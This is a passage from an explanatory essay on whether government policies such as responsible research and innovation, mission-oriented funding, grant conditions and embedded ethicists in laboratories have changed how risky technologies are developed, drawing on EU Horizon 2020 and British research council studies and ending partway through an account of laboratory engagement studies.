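# Has government steering toward responsible innovation changed how risky technologies are developed?

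## What governments tried, and how to tell whether it worked

Since the 1970s, governments have tried to make risky research safer or more useful to society. They have written conditions into grants, placed ethicists in laboratories, required reviews before experiments, and withheld money from some kinds of work while offering it for others. Since about 2010, part of this effort has been called responsible research and innovation (RRI), in which funders ask researchers to anticipate the consequences of their work, involve the public and adjust their work in response. Another part is mission-oriented policy, in which governments use public money and rules to pursue a stated goal, such as making a set of cities climate-neutral by 2030.

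After a three-and-a-half-year study of RRI funded by the European Commission, Peter, Maier and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Monitoring the evolution and benefits of responsible research and innovation in Europe* that its impact is hard to measure in the abstract. They recommended that later studies tie observable benefits to particular activities, and go beyond recording researchers' perceptions that the benefits exist. The advice reflects two difficulties. Researchers can change what they write in response to a policy without changing what they do. Research also changes for other reasons, so a shift that follows a policy may have had other causes.

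### Mad cow disease, modified crops and the turn to the public

European interest in the problem owes much to two British controversies of the 1990s. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") became an epidemic because farmers fed cattle recycled animal protein. The government thought the risk to humans was remote and, fearing an alarmist over-reaction, tried to reassure the public. On 20 March 1996 it announced that BSE had probably passed to humans, and by 2000 more than 80 people had died or were thought to be dying. The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) cleared the government of lying but called the reassurance campaign a mistake. Officials had taken precautions against a danger to humans without telling the public, or the people who had to enforce the precautions, that the danger was possible. The public felt betrayed and lost confidence in official statements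 about risk.

European officials concluded that the dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops was more about who had set the agenda, according to *An unfinished journey?* (Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, 2021), a history of responsible research and innovation (RRI) by three people who helped to shape it. In the officials' view, industry and governments had given other groups too little part in their research plans and had paid too little attention to the public's concerns.

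In 2000 a House of Lords committee declared a crisis of trust. Its chair, Lord Jenkin, looked back on the inquiry at a seminar reported in the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science and Society* (2003). Earlier policy had assumed that people would stop objecting to science as they learned more about it. The committee found this condescending and wanted dialogue and openness instead. But Jenkin warned that forbidding science to proceed without express public support would stifle it or drive it overseas. Another speaker, Bill Durodie of King's College London, rejected this new approach altogether, arguing that public dialogue marginalised expertise, politicised decisions and deflected blame from those in authority.

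Durodie's complaint suggests that later policies are hard to judge because their aims are ambiguous. Owen and his co-authors acknowledge that the European Commission had an instrumental motive as well as a democratic one, because it believed that Europe's competitiveness depended on public acceptance of new technologies. A programme that aims at acceptance can succeed without changing any experiments.

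Britain held a large public debate on GM crops, *GM Nation?*, in 2003. Its organisers reported general unease and little support for early commercialisation. Teaching material from the Open University describes the debate as rushed and too late. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007), in *Moving engagement "upstream"?*, explain that once companies have invested and fixed their applications, a consultation may serve only token purposes, whatever its organisers intend. Wilsdon and Willis (2004), in *See through science*, had already concluded that public engagement had to move "upstream", meaning that scientists should open up the innovation process early, while people could still ask who would own a technology, who would benefit and what it was for.

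The argument for early, or upstream, engagement goes back to David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In 1980 he described what is now called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, steering has become expensive and slow. Early engagement addresses the second problem but largely leaves the first unsolved, because a citizens' panel cannot know the side effects of a product that does not yet exist. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge's own remedies went further. They included keeping several technical options open, so that no one depends on a single design, and preferring systems of many small units to a few very large ones.

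Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, became the test case. The British government worried that the field would face the same public opposition as GM food, so it asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. The two academies reported in 2004 that most of the important decisions about funding and infrastructure still lay ahead. Consulting the public this early was awkward because hardly anyone had heard of nanotechnology. In a survey, those who could say what it was had fairly positive views, while workshop participants, who learned about it and discussed it, expressed a mixture of enthusiasm and worry about long-term risk. The views the academies found therefore depended in part on how they asked.

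### Two versions of responsible research and innovation

In its *Science and Society Action plan* (2001), the European Commission likewise undertook to bring science policy closer to citizens. Its successive research programmes had units called "Science and Society", then "Science in Society", then "Science with and for Society". Responsible research and innovation (RRI) developed within these units. When the Commission held a workshop on RRI in May 2011, few if any of the delegates had heard of it, and the official who opened the meeting asked them to help define it.

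One definition came from René von Schomberg, an official at the Commission. It described a process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another, with an eye to whether an innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. The definition covered marketable products as well as research. A year later the Commission had a more administrative version. The European Commission's *Responsible Research and Innovation* (2012), a short leaflet, divides RRI into six "keys":

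- public engagement, meaning that researchers, industry, policymakers and civil society take part jointly;
- gender equality, both in research staff and in the content of research;
- science education;
- open access, meaning free online access to the publications and data of publicly funded research;
- ethics, including respect for fundamental rights;
- governance, the "umbrella" over the other five, under which policymakers have a duty to prevent harmful or unethical developments.

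The list puzzled academics, because earlier accounts of responsible innovation had said little about science education and nothing about gender. Owen and colleagues give a bureaucratic explanation, that the keys matched work the Commission's science-and-society programme was already doing and so offered continuity to the programme and its staff. Officials then dropped governance, one of the six keys, because they found it too hard to put into a work programme. The Commission had placed the duty to prevent harm under that key. Before settling the budget of Horizon 2020, the European research programme that began in 2014, the Commission also weighed four policy options ranging from business as usual to binding law, and chose the second mildest, "improved business as usual". RRI became a cross-cutting concern of Horizon 2020, but by 2020 its implementation left much to be desired, according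 to *The EU promotes Responsible Research and Innovation in principle*, a policy brief from the IHS, a research institute in Vienna.

The other version came from three British academics, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten. Their paper "Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation" (2013) defined responsible innovation as "taking care of the future" through shared stewardship of science today. It proposed four dimensions instead of topics, described here from a summary by the Fondazione Bassetti, a foundation that works on responsibility in innovation. Anticipation means systematically asking "what if?", beyond the usual calculation of known risks. Reflexivity means that researchers and the institutions that fund them examine their own purposes and assumptions. Inclusion brings new voices into the discussion. Responsiveness is the capacity to change the course of the work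 based on the other three. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a large British public funder, adopted a version of this as the AREA framework (anticipate, reflect, engage, act).

Evaluators can measure most of the keys by counting, such as the share of papers that are free to read, the share of women among researchers, or the number of institutions with an ethics committee. But a project could do well on every key without changing what it builds. The four dimensions describe a way of making decisions, and the test is the last one, which requires somebody to be able and willing to change the plan. This is closer to what the critics of the 1990s wanted, but much harder to observe from outside. Genus and Stirling add that even the academic literature on RRI offers relatively little on who has the power to hold an innovator to account if reflection changes nothing.

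### How missions differ

In mission-oriented policy, a government sets a goal, ideally with a measure and a deadline, and then lines up grants, regulation, public purchasing and private partners behind it. The term has been used in space and military research for decades. It was revived in the 2010s for social problems such as climate change, and it spread quickly. *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies*, published by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, counts 241 active missions in September 2025, down from 261 in 2024 as some early ones ended. The count is imprecise because there is no agreed definition and some governments put the label on ordinary programmes, a habit known as "mission-washing".

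RRI and missions are both promoted as ways to turn research towards the great challenges facing society, and supporters of missions also hope to engage citizens. But their aims differ. *Responsible Research and Innovation*, by Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, emphasises democratic governance of the purposes of research, which leaves the purpose open until people have argued about it. In a mission, the government has largely settled the purpose, and the remaining work is to achieve it. A cancelled experiment might therefore count as a success for RRI, whereas a mission that misses its target has failed, however thoughtfully everyone behaved. The OECD judges that missions have not yet had time to prove themselves fully.

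### Six levers

RRI and missions are broad approaches. To act on either, a government needs a lever, a specific means of changing what researchers or firms do. Levers differ in how they work and in how researchers or firms can get around them.

| Lever | What the government does | The easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant conditions | Makes applicants explain how they will handle the consequences of their work | Write the required paragraph and carry on |
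| Embedded ethicists | Pays ethicists or social scientists to work alongside the scientists | Listen politely and keep the plan |
| Stage gates | Holds back money or permission for the next step until a project passes a review | Describe the next step as too minor to need one |
| Safety rules and funding bans | Makes precautions a condition of public money, or refuses to pay for a type of work | Find another funder or another country |
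| Targeted money | Pays for progress towards a chosen goal | Relabel existing work to fit the goal |
| Law or prices applied to firms | Forbids, requires, taxes or rewards certain products or practices | Move the business, or lobby for exemptions |

The first five levers work mainly through public money, so their influence depends on how much the recipient needs it. A university laboratory that depends on grants has little choice but to accept the conditions, while a company with private investors can turn down the grant. Only the last lever directly reaches such companies, which include most leading AI developers. The escape route in the fourth row is called displacement, which means that restricted work moves to other funders, firms or countries.

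### Three levels at which a policy can have an effect

Suppose a laboratory is developing a coating of metal nanoparticles for food packaging, and its funder introduces a policy on responsible innovation. The laboratory's next grant application includes a page on public dialogue and possible risks, but nothing else changes. This is paper compliance, in which researchers adopt the policy's language without changing their work.

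The laboratory might instead fit better filters to its extraction hoods and start testing each batch for toxicity before sending samples to partners. This changes its safety practice, which covers whatever a laboratory or firm does to prevent harm, but the product is still a metal nanoparticle coating. If the team replaces the metal particles with a plant-based film, or stops working on coatings to study how shops could do without packaging, the policy has changed the research direction, meaning the questions people study and the designs they build.

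A policy that works at one level may do nothing at the others. A rule about filters can protect workers even if no grant application mentions responsibility, and a change of direction can lead to a more dangerous design. Wording alone has some value, since a written promise gives a reviewer something to enforce later, but it is weak evidence of any further change. Genus and Stirling warn of a related problem between the second and third levels, which is that RRI can end up devoted to finding the best way to carry out a course that existing players have already chosen, with little attention to whether it was the right one.

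Evaluations tend to focus on the level that is easiest to measure. Peter and colleagues assembled 36 indicators of RRI across the countries of the European Union, including the share of research organisations with gender equality plans, the share of publications in open access and an index of national ethics committees. Some of these capture real changes in institutions, but none measures laboratory containment, testing before release or abandoned designs. The team also noted that where the law requires every institution to have an ethics committee, the indicator stops changing. Its value is then the same whether the committees do excellent work or none.

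### What would have happened anyway

Saying that a policy caused a change means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the policy, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every claim of success or failure depends on some substitute for it, and poor substitutes are common.

Counting grant proposals that discuss social consequences is a weak way to tell whether government steering worked. If their share rises from a tenth to nine tenths after a funder adds a question on the subject, the increase mostly shows that applicants answered the question. Even a rise in toxicity tests, which would be more solid evidence, might have come from a recent accident, cheaper equipment or pressure from insurers rather than from government policy.

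Comparing participants with everyone else introduces a different error. Peter and colleagues found that researchers with European funding knew more about RRI than others did, expected more benefits from it and were more likely to practise it. They may have learned this through the funding, or researchers who already cared about public engagement may have been more likely to apply for funding or to win it. The surveys behind the indicators may also be skewed, because only 18 per cent of the contacts at higher education institutions and 14 per cent of those at public research organisations answered, and organisations with something to report may have been the most likely to reply.

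*GM Nation?* had the same problem. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) reported that people's attitudes hardened the more they engaged with GM issues. Learning may have hardened opinion, but Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon note that many who came to the open events already had firm positions, and committed opponents would also be the most likely to read up on the subject.

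Interviews cannot show how much of a change would have happened without the policy. A chemist may sincerely report that conversations with an ethicist led her to choose a safer solvent, but she cannot know whether a colleague or a new regulation would have led her to the same choice. She may also feel some pressure to speak well of a scheme that pays part of her salary. Interviews are still good evidence of how a change came about, once there is other reason to think the policy mattered.

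People also sometimes use forecasts as the counterfactual. At the 2003 seminar, the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, said the open handling of the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic had helped to control the disease earlier than predicted. But if the forecast was too pessimistic, the disease could have been controlled earlier than predicted even if openness made no difference.

### Difference-in-differences

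A better substitute is a similar group that the policy did not affect. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in that group from the change in the affected group. For example, one country might require laboratories to assess new materials for toxicity while a neighbouring country does not. Researchers would record the share of laboratories in each country that run such tests before and after the rule.

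| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the rule | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Country without it | 25% | 40% | +15 points |

Someone who looked only at the first country would credit the rule with 30 points. Someone who compared the two countries afterwards would credit it with 10. Difference-in-differences gives

(50 − 20) − (40 − 25) = 15 points.

The reasoning is that testing was spreading anyway, so without the rule the first country would have gained the same 15 points as its neighbour and reached 35 per cent. It reached 50 per cent, so the estimated effect of the rule is 15 points.

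The method assumes that the two countries would have followed parallel trends without the rule. Researchers cannot prove this, but they can check whether the trends were parallel in the years before the rule. If an accident in the first country would have added 25 points even without the rule, the rule added only 5. Imitation would instead make the method understate the rule's effect. If 5 of the neighbour's 15 points came from laboratories that voluntarily copied the rule, the true effect would be 20 points.

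The most serious problem for studies of bans is displacement, where projects move abroad instead of stopping. Suppose two countries each have 100 projects of a risky kind, one bans public funding for them, and 30 projects move from that country to the other. The first country now has 70 projects and the second has 130. A difference-in-differences estimate gives (70 − 100) − (130 − 100) = −60, which looks like a large reduction, although the two countries still have 200 projects between them. Studies of bans therefore need to track where projects go.

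The method also needs a policy that didn't apply to everyone. The limits on American federal money for stem-cell research applied to one field in one country, so economists could compare it with other fields and countries. The Commission applied RRI across all of Horizon 2020, which left no part of the programme for comparison. Researchers also need the same measurements for both groups, from before and after the policy. Databases hold decades of publications and patents, but few funders recorded how carefully laboratories worked before a policy began, and projects that scientists decided against seldom appear in any record.

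## Responsibility as a condition in research grants

A grant condition is the easiest way for a government to steer research, because a funder already decides who gets the money and can add a condition without a new law. But several groups of people must act on the condition before it can affect a laboratory. Officials write it into a policy document, and other officials turn the policy into a call, the notice that describes the available money and how to apply for it. Applicants respond with proposals, reviewers score them against set criteria, and the winners do the research.

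The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme and the British engineering research council both tried, on a large scale, to make responsibility a condition of research grants. In both cases, the condition was prominent in the policy documents but mostly absent when reviewers scored proposals.

### Horizon 2020, from policy to scoring

*Improve Alignment Of Research Policy And Societal Values* (Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues, 2020) gives the most thorough account of the European attempt. Horizon 2020 had nearly €80 billion to spend between 2014 and 2020, and the Commission had declared responsible research and innovation (RRI) a priority across the whole programme. By the time of the study, €1.88 billion, a little over 2 per cent of the budget, had gone to more than 1,100 projects related to some dimension of RRI, in fields from graphene to artificial intelligence.

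The team first read the programme's documents in each of its 19 parts, from general policy down to calls, proposal templates and scoring criteria. They then interviewed 257 people from seven groups with a stake in the programme. Finally, they searched the stated objectives of all 13,644 projects in the Commission's public database, using 10 to 12 keywords for each of the six keys, and scored every project on each key.

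RRI was easy to find in the strategy documents, less common in the calls, and largely missing from the criteria that reviewers used. In most of the 19 parts, those criteria contained none of the keys. Many people working on funded projects were unaware of RRI, even where the documents governing their part of the programme mentioned it. Novitzky and colleagues concluded that applicants had little consistent incentive to treat RRI as relevant when designing projects.

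They also cite a survey of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 grants, the vast majority of whom did not know the concept. The survey came from MoRRI, the monitoring project whose results Peter and colleagues summarised. According to its *Monitoring the evolution and benefits of responsible Research and Innovation* (2018), MoRRI also questioned a control group of researchers without European funding. Few funded researchers knew the concept, even though Peter and colleagues found that they knew more about RRI than others.

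The authors acknowledge that they took a snapshot, so they could not follow changes over time or say much about causes. They note that they would have learned more about individual projects from more interviews and case studies, and that Horizon 2020 was still running. They still call the progress "nontrivial", given how science has traditionally worked. The text search is a further limit, because a team that consulted patients without using any of the keywords would score zero, while a team could score well by pasting in the right phrases. The study is therefore strong evidence about wording and scoring, but weak evidence about what happened in laboratories.

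### Eight parts of the programme

In *Challenges in the implementation of responsible research and innovation across Horizon 2020*, Tabarés, Loeber and colleagues (2022) used documents and 112 interviews to examine eight of the 19 parts more closely. Their study came from the same European project as the 2020 study, so it adds detail but is not an independent check. The table simplifies their classification, which they already describe as a simplification.

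| Part of Horizon 2020 | Budget (€ billion) | Where RRI appeared |
|---|---|---|
| European Research Council (basic research) | 13.0 | Nowhere |
| Industrial technologies | 13.0 | Some aspects in projects |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (research careers) | 6.1 | Programme, calls and projects |
| Food and agriculture | 3.7 | Programme, calls, projects and scoring criteria |
| Climate and environment | 3.0 | Programme, calls and projects |
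| Security | 1.7 | Programme, calls and projects |
| Nuclear energy | 1.6 | Nowhere |
| Widening participation (for countries with weaker research systems) | 0.9 | Programme |

These eight parts had a combined budget of about €43 billion. RRI reached the scoring criteria in only one of them, which had less than a tenth of that money. Some individual keys got further than RRI as a whole. For example, a few entered the criteria for the career grants.

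The interviews help explain the pattern. The European Research Council funds proposals on scientific excellence alone and guards its independence from the Commission. One interviewee there saw RRI as a burden that took up valuable space in an application. For the career grants, applicants filled in a table of ethical issues, but the Commission told reviewers to ignore ethics, which a separate board handled. In security research, the "citizens" whom projects engaged were practitioners, public authorities and industry representatives. In several parts of the programme, most of the national advisers who help researchers apply had not heard of RRI.

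Food research looks like the exception, but this may owe little to the policy. Food projects already brought farmers, companies and scientists together, and Tabarés and colleagues report that much of the responsible practice they saw existed independently of the Commission's version of RRI. Even there, dealing with ethics usually meant submitting a data management plan, consent forms and a privacy policy. Harder questions, such as the treatment of animals or who should have access to the genetic resources of modified plants, received less attention.

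Some conditions did affect how researchers worked. A participant in one security project said the team had to get clearance from the data protection authorities before its demonstrations. Open access, an official Commission policy, was well known even among people at the European Research Council who had never heard of RRI. In both cases researchers knew exactly what they had to do, but neither condition required them to reconsider what they were studying.

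### The British research council

The British engineering research council started with nanoscience, requiring applicants to a 2009 call to reflect on the wider social, health and environmental risks of their work. In 2011 it used an early form of its AREA framework to help decide about SPICE, a disputed climate-engineering project. It adopted the framework for everyone it funded in 2013, but left universities to work out how to apply it.

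*Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation* (Owen, Pansera and colleagues, 2020) examined what happened next. Two of the four authors had helped develop the framework, so they had no obvious motive to understate its success. The team read the 299 calls the council published between 2013 and early 2017, searched its databases for every proposal from April 2009 to February 2017, and interviewed 11 staff members and 13 academics.

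The share of calls that mentioned RRI, under that name or a similar one, rose from 5 per cent in 2013 to 34 per cent in 2016, but the council came to ask less of applicants. The few early calls tended to tell applicants to build RRI activities into their proposals. In 2015 staff added a short paragraph about the framework to the template for calls, and most later mentions were just this paragraph. Over the whole period, 59 per cent of the calls that mentioned RRI merely pointed applicants to the framework. Only two calls out of 299 explicitly linked it to how reviewers would evaluate proposals. A member of staff explained that research quality always came first and that RRI was usually a small part of some other criterion.

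Applicants mentioned RRI in 0.8 per cent of proposals in 2013–14, 0.2 per cent in 2014–15 and 1.2 per cent in 2015–16. The number of such proposals then seems to have fallen sharply in 2016–17, although the data do not cover the last weeks of that year. The council also runs an open call for work on any topic within its field. In almost eight years, only eight open-call proposals mentioned RRI, and the council funded two.

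Funding for projects with an RRI element was concentrated in a few areas: 47 per cent went to quantum technology, 25 per cent to centres that train doctoral students and 9 per cent to synthetic biology. These percentages count whole grants, of which RRI was probably a small part. In the calls for these grants, the council had required applicants to address RRI, or at least told them at some length that it expected them to follow the framework.

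The wording of the call probably explains the clusters better than the field does. Staff said they put RRI into calls on sensitive topics, and researchers in those fields might have raised it without prompting. But quantum physicists and synthetic biologists could use the open call too, and hardly anyone who used it mentioned RRI.

The doctoral centres are the best evidence on how much the strength of a condition matters, because the council changed it. In its 2013 call it encouraged centres to teach RRI, without making this compulsory or including it in the criteria for funding. It went on to fund 115 centres. At a review in December 2016 it asked each of them what it was doing to help students think about the wider ethical issues around their work:

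- 91 per cent reported some activity related to ethics, and 60 per cent reported specific ethics training.
- 3.5 per cent, or about four centres, reported specific training in line with the AREA framework.
- A further 13 per cent mentioned RRI vaguely or as something they hoped to do.

Each centre had only 100 words for its answer, so a few may have left out training they provided, but the gap between 60 and 3.5 per cent is large. Most centres seem to have offered the ethics teaching that universities already knew how to provide. Interviewees described the same habit elsewhere, with researchers treating RRI as another name for research integrity, laboratory health and safety, or talking to the public.

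In its 2018 call, the council made the training compulsory for all doctoral students. Centres had to show that they had set aside resources for it, and some priority areas had to offer more. The council funded 75 centres on these terms in early 2019. In 2020 Owen and colleagues saw considerable potential in the first signs from these centres, but had no measurements of the training or its effects. The requirement almost certainly produced more courses, but it would take many years to learn whether the students will choose different research because of them.

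### An applicant's arithmetic

Applicants had good reasons to do the minimum, as a made-up example shows. An engineer is applying for a grant of €1 million. If she includes a standard paragraph on responsibility, she has a 15 per cent chance of winning. She could instead write a serious plan for workshops with people who might live near the technology. This would use €60,000 of the grant and a page of the proposal that she would otherwise fill with technical argument. Losing the page lowers her chance to 13 per cent. If reviewers give no points for responsibility, her choice looks like this:

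| | Chance of winning | Money left for research | Expected research money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard paragraph | 15% | €1,000,000 | €150,000 |
| Serious plan | 13% | €940,000 | €122,200 |

The serious plan costs her almost €28,000 in expected research money. She will write it only if the workshops are worth at least that much to her for other reasons. A few researchers do value them that much, which may be why eight open-call proposals still mentioned RRI.

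If the funder awards points for responsibility, they must raise her chance from 13 to about 16 per cent to make the serious plan worthwhile, since 16 per cent of €940,000 is roughly €150,000. But this works only if the standard paragraph does not earn the same points. If reviewers cannot tell the difference and both versions gain three percentage points, the paragraph yields 18 per cent of €1 million, or €180,000, while the plan still yields about €150,000, so the paragraph is again the better choice for her.

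So it matters who does the scoring. The same member of the British council's staff said the council would be unlikely to bring in a social scientist to review such a small part of a proposal. It also matters whether the funder checks later, because otherwise an applicant who wins with a serious plan can quietly shrink the workshops and spend the money on equipment.

The funder controls only some of researchers' incentives. Academics told Owen and colleagues that RRI could be a risk for people early in their careers, because it took time away from the activities that lead to promotion. Even conscientious people in this position could be expected to comply only on paper, so paper compliance does not show that they are indifferent to the consequences of their work. Novitzky and colleagues make a similar point about the survey of grantees, which is that not knowing the term RRI does not make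 a researcher irresponsible.

### Looking for effects beyond the paperwork

A condition that seems from the documents to have failed might still have changed practice in ways a keyword search would miss. The Commission paid for two projects that looked for such changes, MoRRI (2014–2018) and its successor SUPER MoRRI (2019–2023).

MoRRI carried out 21 case studies of measures such as integrity workshops, gender criteria in grants and citizen science. The progress report, *In-depth case studies on the benefits of RRI across scientific disciplines* (Wuketich, Lang and Grießler, 2016), describes many signs of benefit. Organisations had set up procedures for transparency and data handling that they would otherwise have lacked, and attention to ethics or to the people affected could often save money by avoiding lawsuits and redundant research. But the researchers could not establish that RRI had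 caused the benefits. Evaluations were missing or had come too soon after the measures began, and economic gains were especially hard to quantify. Wuketich and colleagues concluded that only comprehensive long-term studies could show whether RRI was responsible. The selection of cases may also have been biased in RRI's favour, since the Commission suggested the candidates for the first round and the project's own partners suggested many of the later ones.

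The successor project did not close the gap. In the *SUPER MoRRI Final Report*, Lindner, Woolley and colleagues (2024) argue that it is impossible, even in theory, to say definitively what caused an impact, because research systems have so many actors, processes and delays. This seems too pessimistic, since a funder could randomly choose half of its calls for proposals, score responsibility only in those, and compare what the grant winners in each half were doing three years later.

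SUPER MoRRI also abandoned the specific national indicators that MoRRI had developed. By then the Commission was telling many of the projects it funded to show how they contributed to those indicators. A small citizen-science project can hardly change a figure for a whole country, so the instruction encouraged a second round of compliance on paper only, this time in reports on results.

The new data show that organisations take research ethics more seriously than public engagement. Among 122 European research organisations, 86 per cent backed research ethics and integrity with firm rules or incentives, such as compulsory ethical approval, while 48 per cent did so for public engagement. In a separate survey of researchers, about two thirds said they had worked with each of several kinds of partner outside academia in at least a few recent projects. The report gives the number of respondents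 as 4,180 in the text and 122 under the charts, so the two-thirds figure needs some caution. If it is right, working with outside partners is common even though few researchers use the vocabulary of RRI. There is no comparable survey from before the policy, so nobody can say whether RRI made such work more common.

### Did the idea fail, or only its implementation?

Advocates of RRI accept most of these findings but argue that people were disappointed by a thin substitute for RRI. In *An unfinished journey?*, Owen and colleagues argue that the original aim was to change how society directs innovation, and that the Commission never tried to do this and settled for the keys instead. Von Schomberg left the department in charge of RRI in 2012, and others soon followed. A new research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, arrived in 2015 with different priorities. Owen and colleagues add that RRI did build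 an international community of researchers and practitioners, and that changing the culture of research is slow work that has only begun.

The British study compares RRI with the research councils' earlier push for academics to think about the economic and social impact of their work. That effort took about a decade, and the councils used money, sustained leadership, formal expectations and eventually sanctions to change attitudes. In 2014, impact counted for the first time in a national assessment of universities, with future funding at stake. The comparison supports the claim that RRI was badly implemented and weakens the claim that it mainly needed time.

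If culture had been changing slowly, signs of RRI should also have increased from year to year, but in Britain the number of proposals that mentioned it rose and then fell. Progress depended on a few committed individuals, and one interviewee said that RRI "literally fell apart" at an organisation when a senior supporter left. However, four years is a short time to judge a culture, and interviewees in both the British and the European research found younger researchers more open to RRI. Slow cultural change remains possible, but the figures so far do not support it.

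Stronger incentives would also make it a problem again that applicants can meet a requirement with a well-written paragraph. Some of the British interviewees complained that nobody seriously questioned applicants' claims about impact. One said that researchers wrote about the social good of their work only to get funding. Applicants had learned to describe impact because it helped them win grants, and they could learn to describe responsibility for the same reason.

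It is also hard to separate problems with implementing RRI from problems with the idea itself. Tabarés and colleagues trace the weak implementation partly to vague guidance and a lack of resources, which a determined funder could fix. They also found conflicts that better guidance would not remove. Scientists at the European Research Council thought judging proposals on anything except excellence threatened their autonomy. Some people in industrial research feared ethical standards and open science would put them at a disadvantage against competitors. Governments wanted research to produce economic growth. A funder that gave RRI serious weight when scoring proposals would sometimes have to reject the better science or the more profitable technology, and most funders avoided that choice.

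The advocates are right that no one has tried a condition on this scale that is both scored by competent reviewers and checked afterwards. The failure of the weak version is therefore weak evidence of how a strong one would do. But the weakness was not just an oversight, so anyone who proposes a stronger version needs to explain why funders would choose it next time.

### After Horizon 2020

The Commission reorganised its science-and-society unit in 2019. In Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027, it merged the budget line that had funded most RRI work into the line for countries with weaker research systems. The law establishing the programme still includes the aim of involving citizens in designing "responsible research and innovation agendas", but RRI is far less visible than it was.

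One part of the responsible innovation agenda, open science, became stronger. Applicants to Horizon Europe must describe how they will practise it, for example by sharing their data and publications, and reviewers judge these plans as part of the score for excellence. Owen and colleagues think this may be the first public research programme in the world to do so. Reviewers can also assess how a project engages citizens, so some of the older ambition survives. But open science, which gained a secure place in the scoring, was the easiest element for officials to specify and interferes least with scientists' choice of subject.

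Lindner and colleagues attribute the wider decline partly to an old worry that Europe is falling behind its competitors in science and technology. This worry has shaped European research policy since the 1960s and crowded out other aims. They also blame RRI's supporters for failing to connect it with efforts, then gaining political support, to direct research at problems such as climate change. RRI is now often called "open and responsible research and innovation", and some national funders use the idea more than the Commission does. The team recommends that funders in future programmes give RRI more weight when they assess researchers and proposals.

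In Britain the official commitment grew for a time. The engineering council's plan for 2016–2019 mentioned RRI once, without promising any results or money. Its 2019 plan mentioned RRI throughout and listed specific actions, and the council set up a working group to spread understanding of RRI among its own staff. At about the same time, British research policymakers were trying to reduce the paperwork that funders demanded from researchers.

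## Ethicists and social scientists inside research programmes

Researchers settle the outline of a project before it is funded, but they leave many decisions for later, such as which chemical to use, how to dispose of it and what to try when an experiment fails. To influence these decisions, some governments have paid ethicists and social scientists to work alongside researchers and question them while they can still change their plans. People in the field call this stage the "midstream" because it comes after decisions about funding and before decisions about regulation and use.

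The approach partly answers Collingridge's dilemma of control, because a visitor in the laboratory can keep asking questions as the researchers learn more about possible harms. But the visitor normally has no authority over them and has to rely on persuasion.

### The American nanotechnology law

In 2003, the US Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which required federal agencies to ensure that ethical, legal and environmental concerns were considered while nanotechnology was still developing. Agencies also had to combine research on those concerns with the technical research "insofar as possible". Fisher (2008) stresses in *Laboratory Engagements* that lawmakers wanted the societal research to influence the direction of the technical work.

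The law coincided with rapid growth in scholarship. According to *The larger world of nano* (Mody, 2008), research on the ethical, legal and social issues of nanotechnology barely existed before 2003. Five years later, the field had a journal, a professional society and a presence in many research institutions. However, more scholarship does not by itself change laboratory work, and the law also told agencies to promote nanotechnology. *Legislating the Laboratory* (Phelps and Fisher, 2011) studied a nanomaterials company to see whether promotion and precaution coexisted or competed in its laboratory.

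Erik Fisher wrote his doctoral thesis on how to carry out the law's mandate and spent almost three years as an "embedded humanist" in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. He turned the method he developed there into a project called *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*. The project page of the same name from CSPO, his research centre at Arizona State University, records a National Science Foundation grant of $540,000 in April 2009 for 20 laboratory studies, or about $27,000 each.

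### Twelve weeks in a laboratory

A STIR study normally lasts twelve weeks. The visitor first interviews researchers about the aims of their work, how they make decisions and how the work relates to society, then follows the work in person. *What happens in the Lab* (2011) describes how Schuurbiers spent 8 to 12 hours a week with biologists, first at Delft in the Netherlands and then at Arizona State University, and joined their group meetings when he could. At the end of a study, the visitor repeats the first interview and looks for differences in the answers.

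Between the two interviews, the visitor and the researcher meet regularly to discuss a decision the researcher is facing, using a sheet of paper with four boxes. The last column of this table shows the boxes filled in for a case from Fisher's first study in Colorado, in which an engineer was trying to grow carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon).

| Box | What goes in it | The engineer's decision |
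|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | The decision to make | Can nanotubes grow inside a fibre? |
| Considerations | Anything that bears on the decision | The size and properties of the fibre, the procedure, and the "messy" catalyst |
| Alternatives | The available options | At first only ferrocene, an iron compound; later also ferrofluid, a liquid containing magnetic particles |
| Outcomes | What the researcher chooses and what comes of it | Ferrocene failed and ferrofluid worked |

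Ethical issues come up in conversation about the research rather than from a list the visitor brings. Schuurbiers began with ordinary questions. Asking whether a researcher would repeat a test, for example, could lead to a conversation about money or a supervisor's expectations. He asked why a freezer was locked and whether the cells would survive if someone threw them into a lake. He also asked whether the research benefited society, and whether it should. The researchers were free to ignore anything that came up.

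Many researchers at first denied that they had any choices to discuss. *STIR*, the project's annual report (Fisher and Guston, 2012), quotes a laboratory director who told the visitor, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, at the end of an exercise with the sheet, a participant in the same study exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!"

### What the researchers changed

The engineer in Colorado made the most extensive changes, adopting a new catalyst and a different disposal method, modifying the experimental set-up and writing safety rules. Of the three researchers Fisher worked with closely in that study, only this engineer changed practices related to health, safety or the environment. A doctoral dissertation from August 2007 describes growing nanotubes with ferrofluid, so the new catalyst remained in use.

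Fisher and Guston describe several changes from the later studies:

- After Schuurbiers gave a presentation that questioned safety practices, several people in the laboratory started wearing lab coats again.
- An environmental engineer called a conversation about waste "a waste of time", but soon stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal rubbish. He called a meeting about whether they counted as hazardous waste, which the group could not settle.
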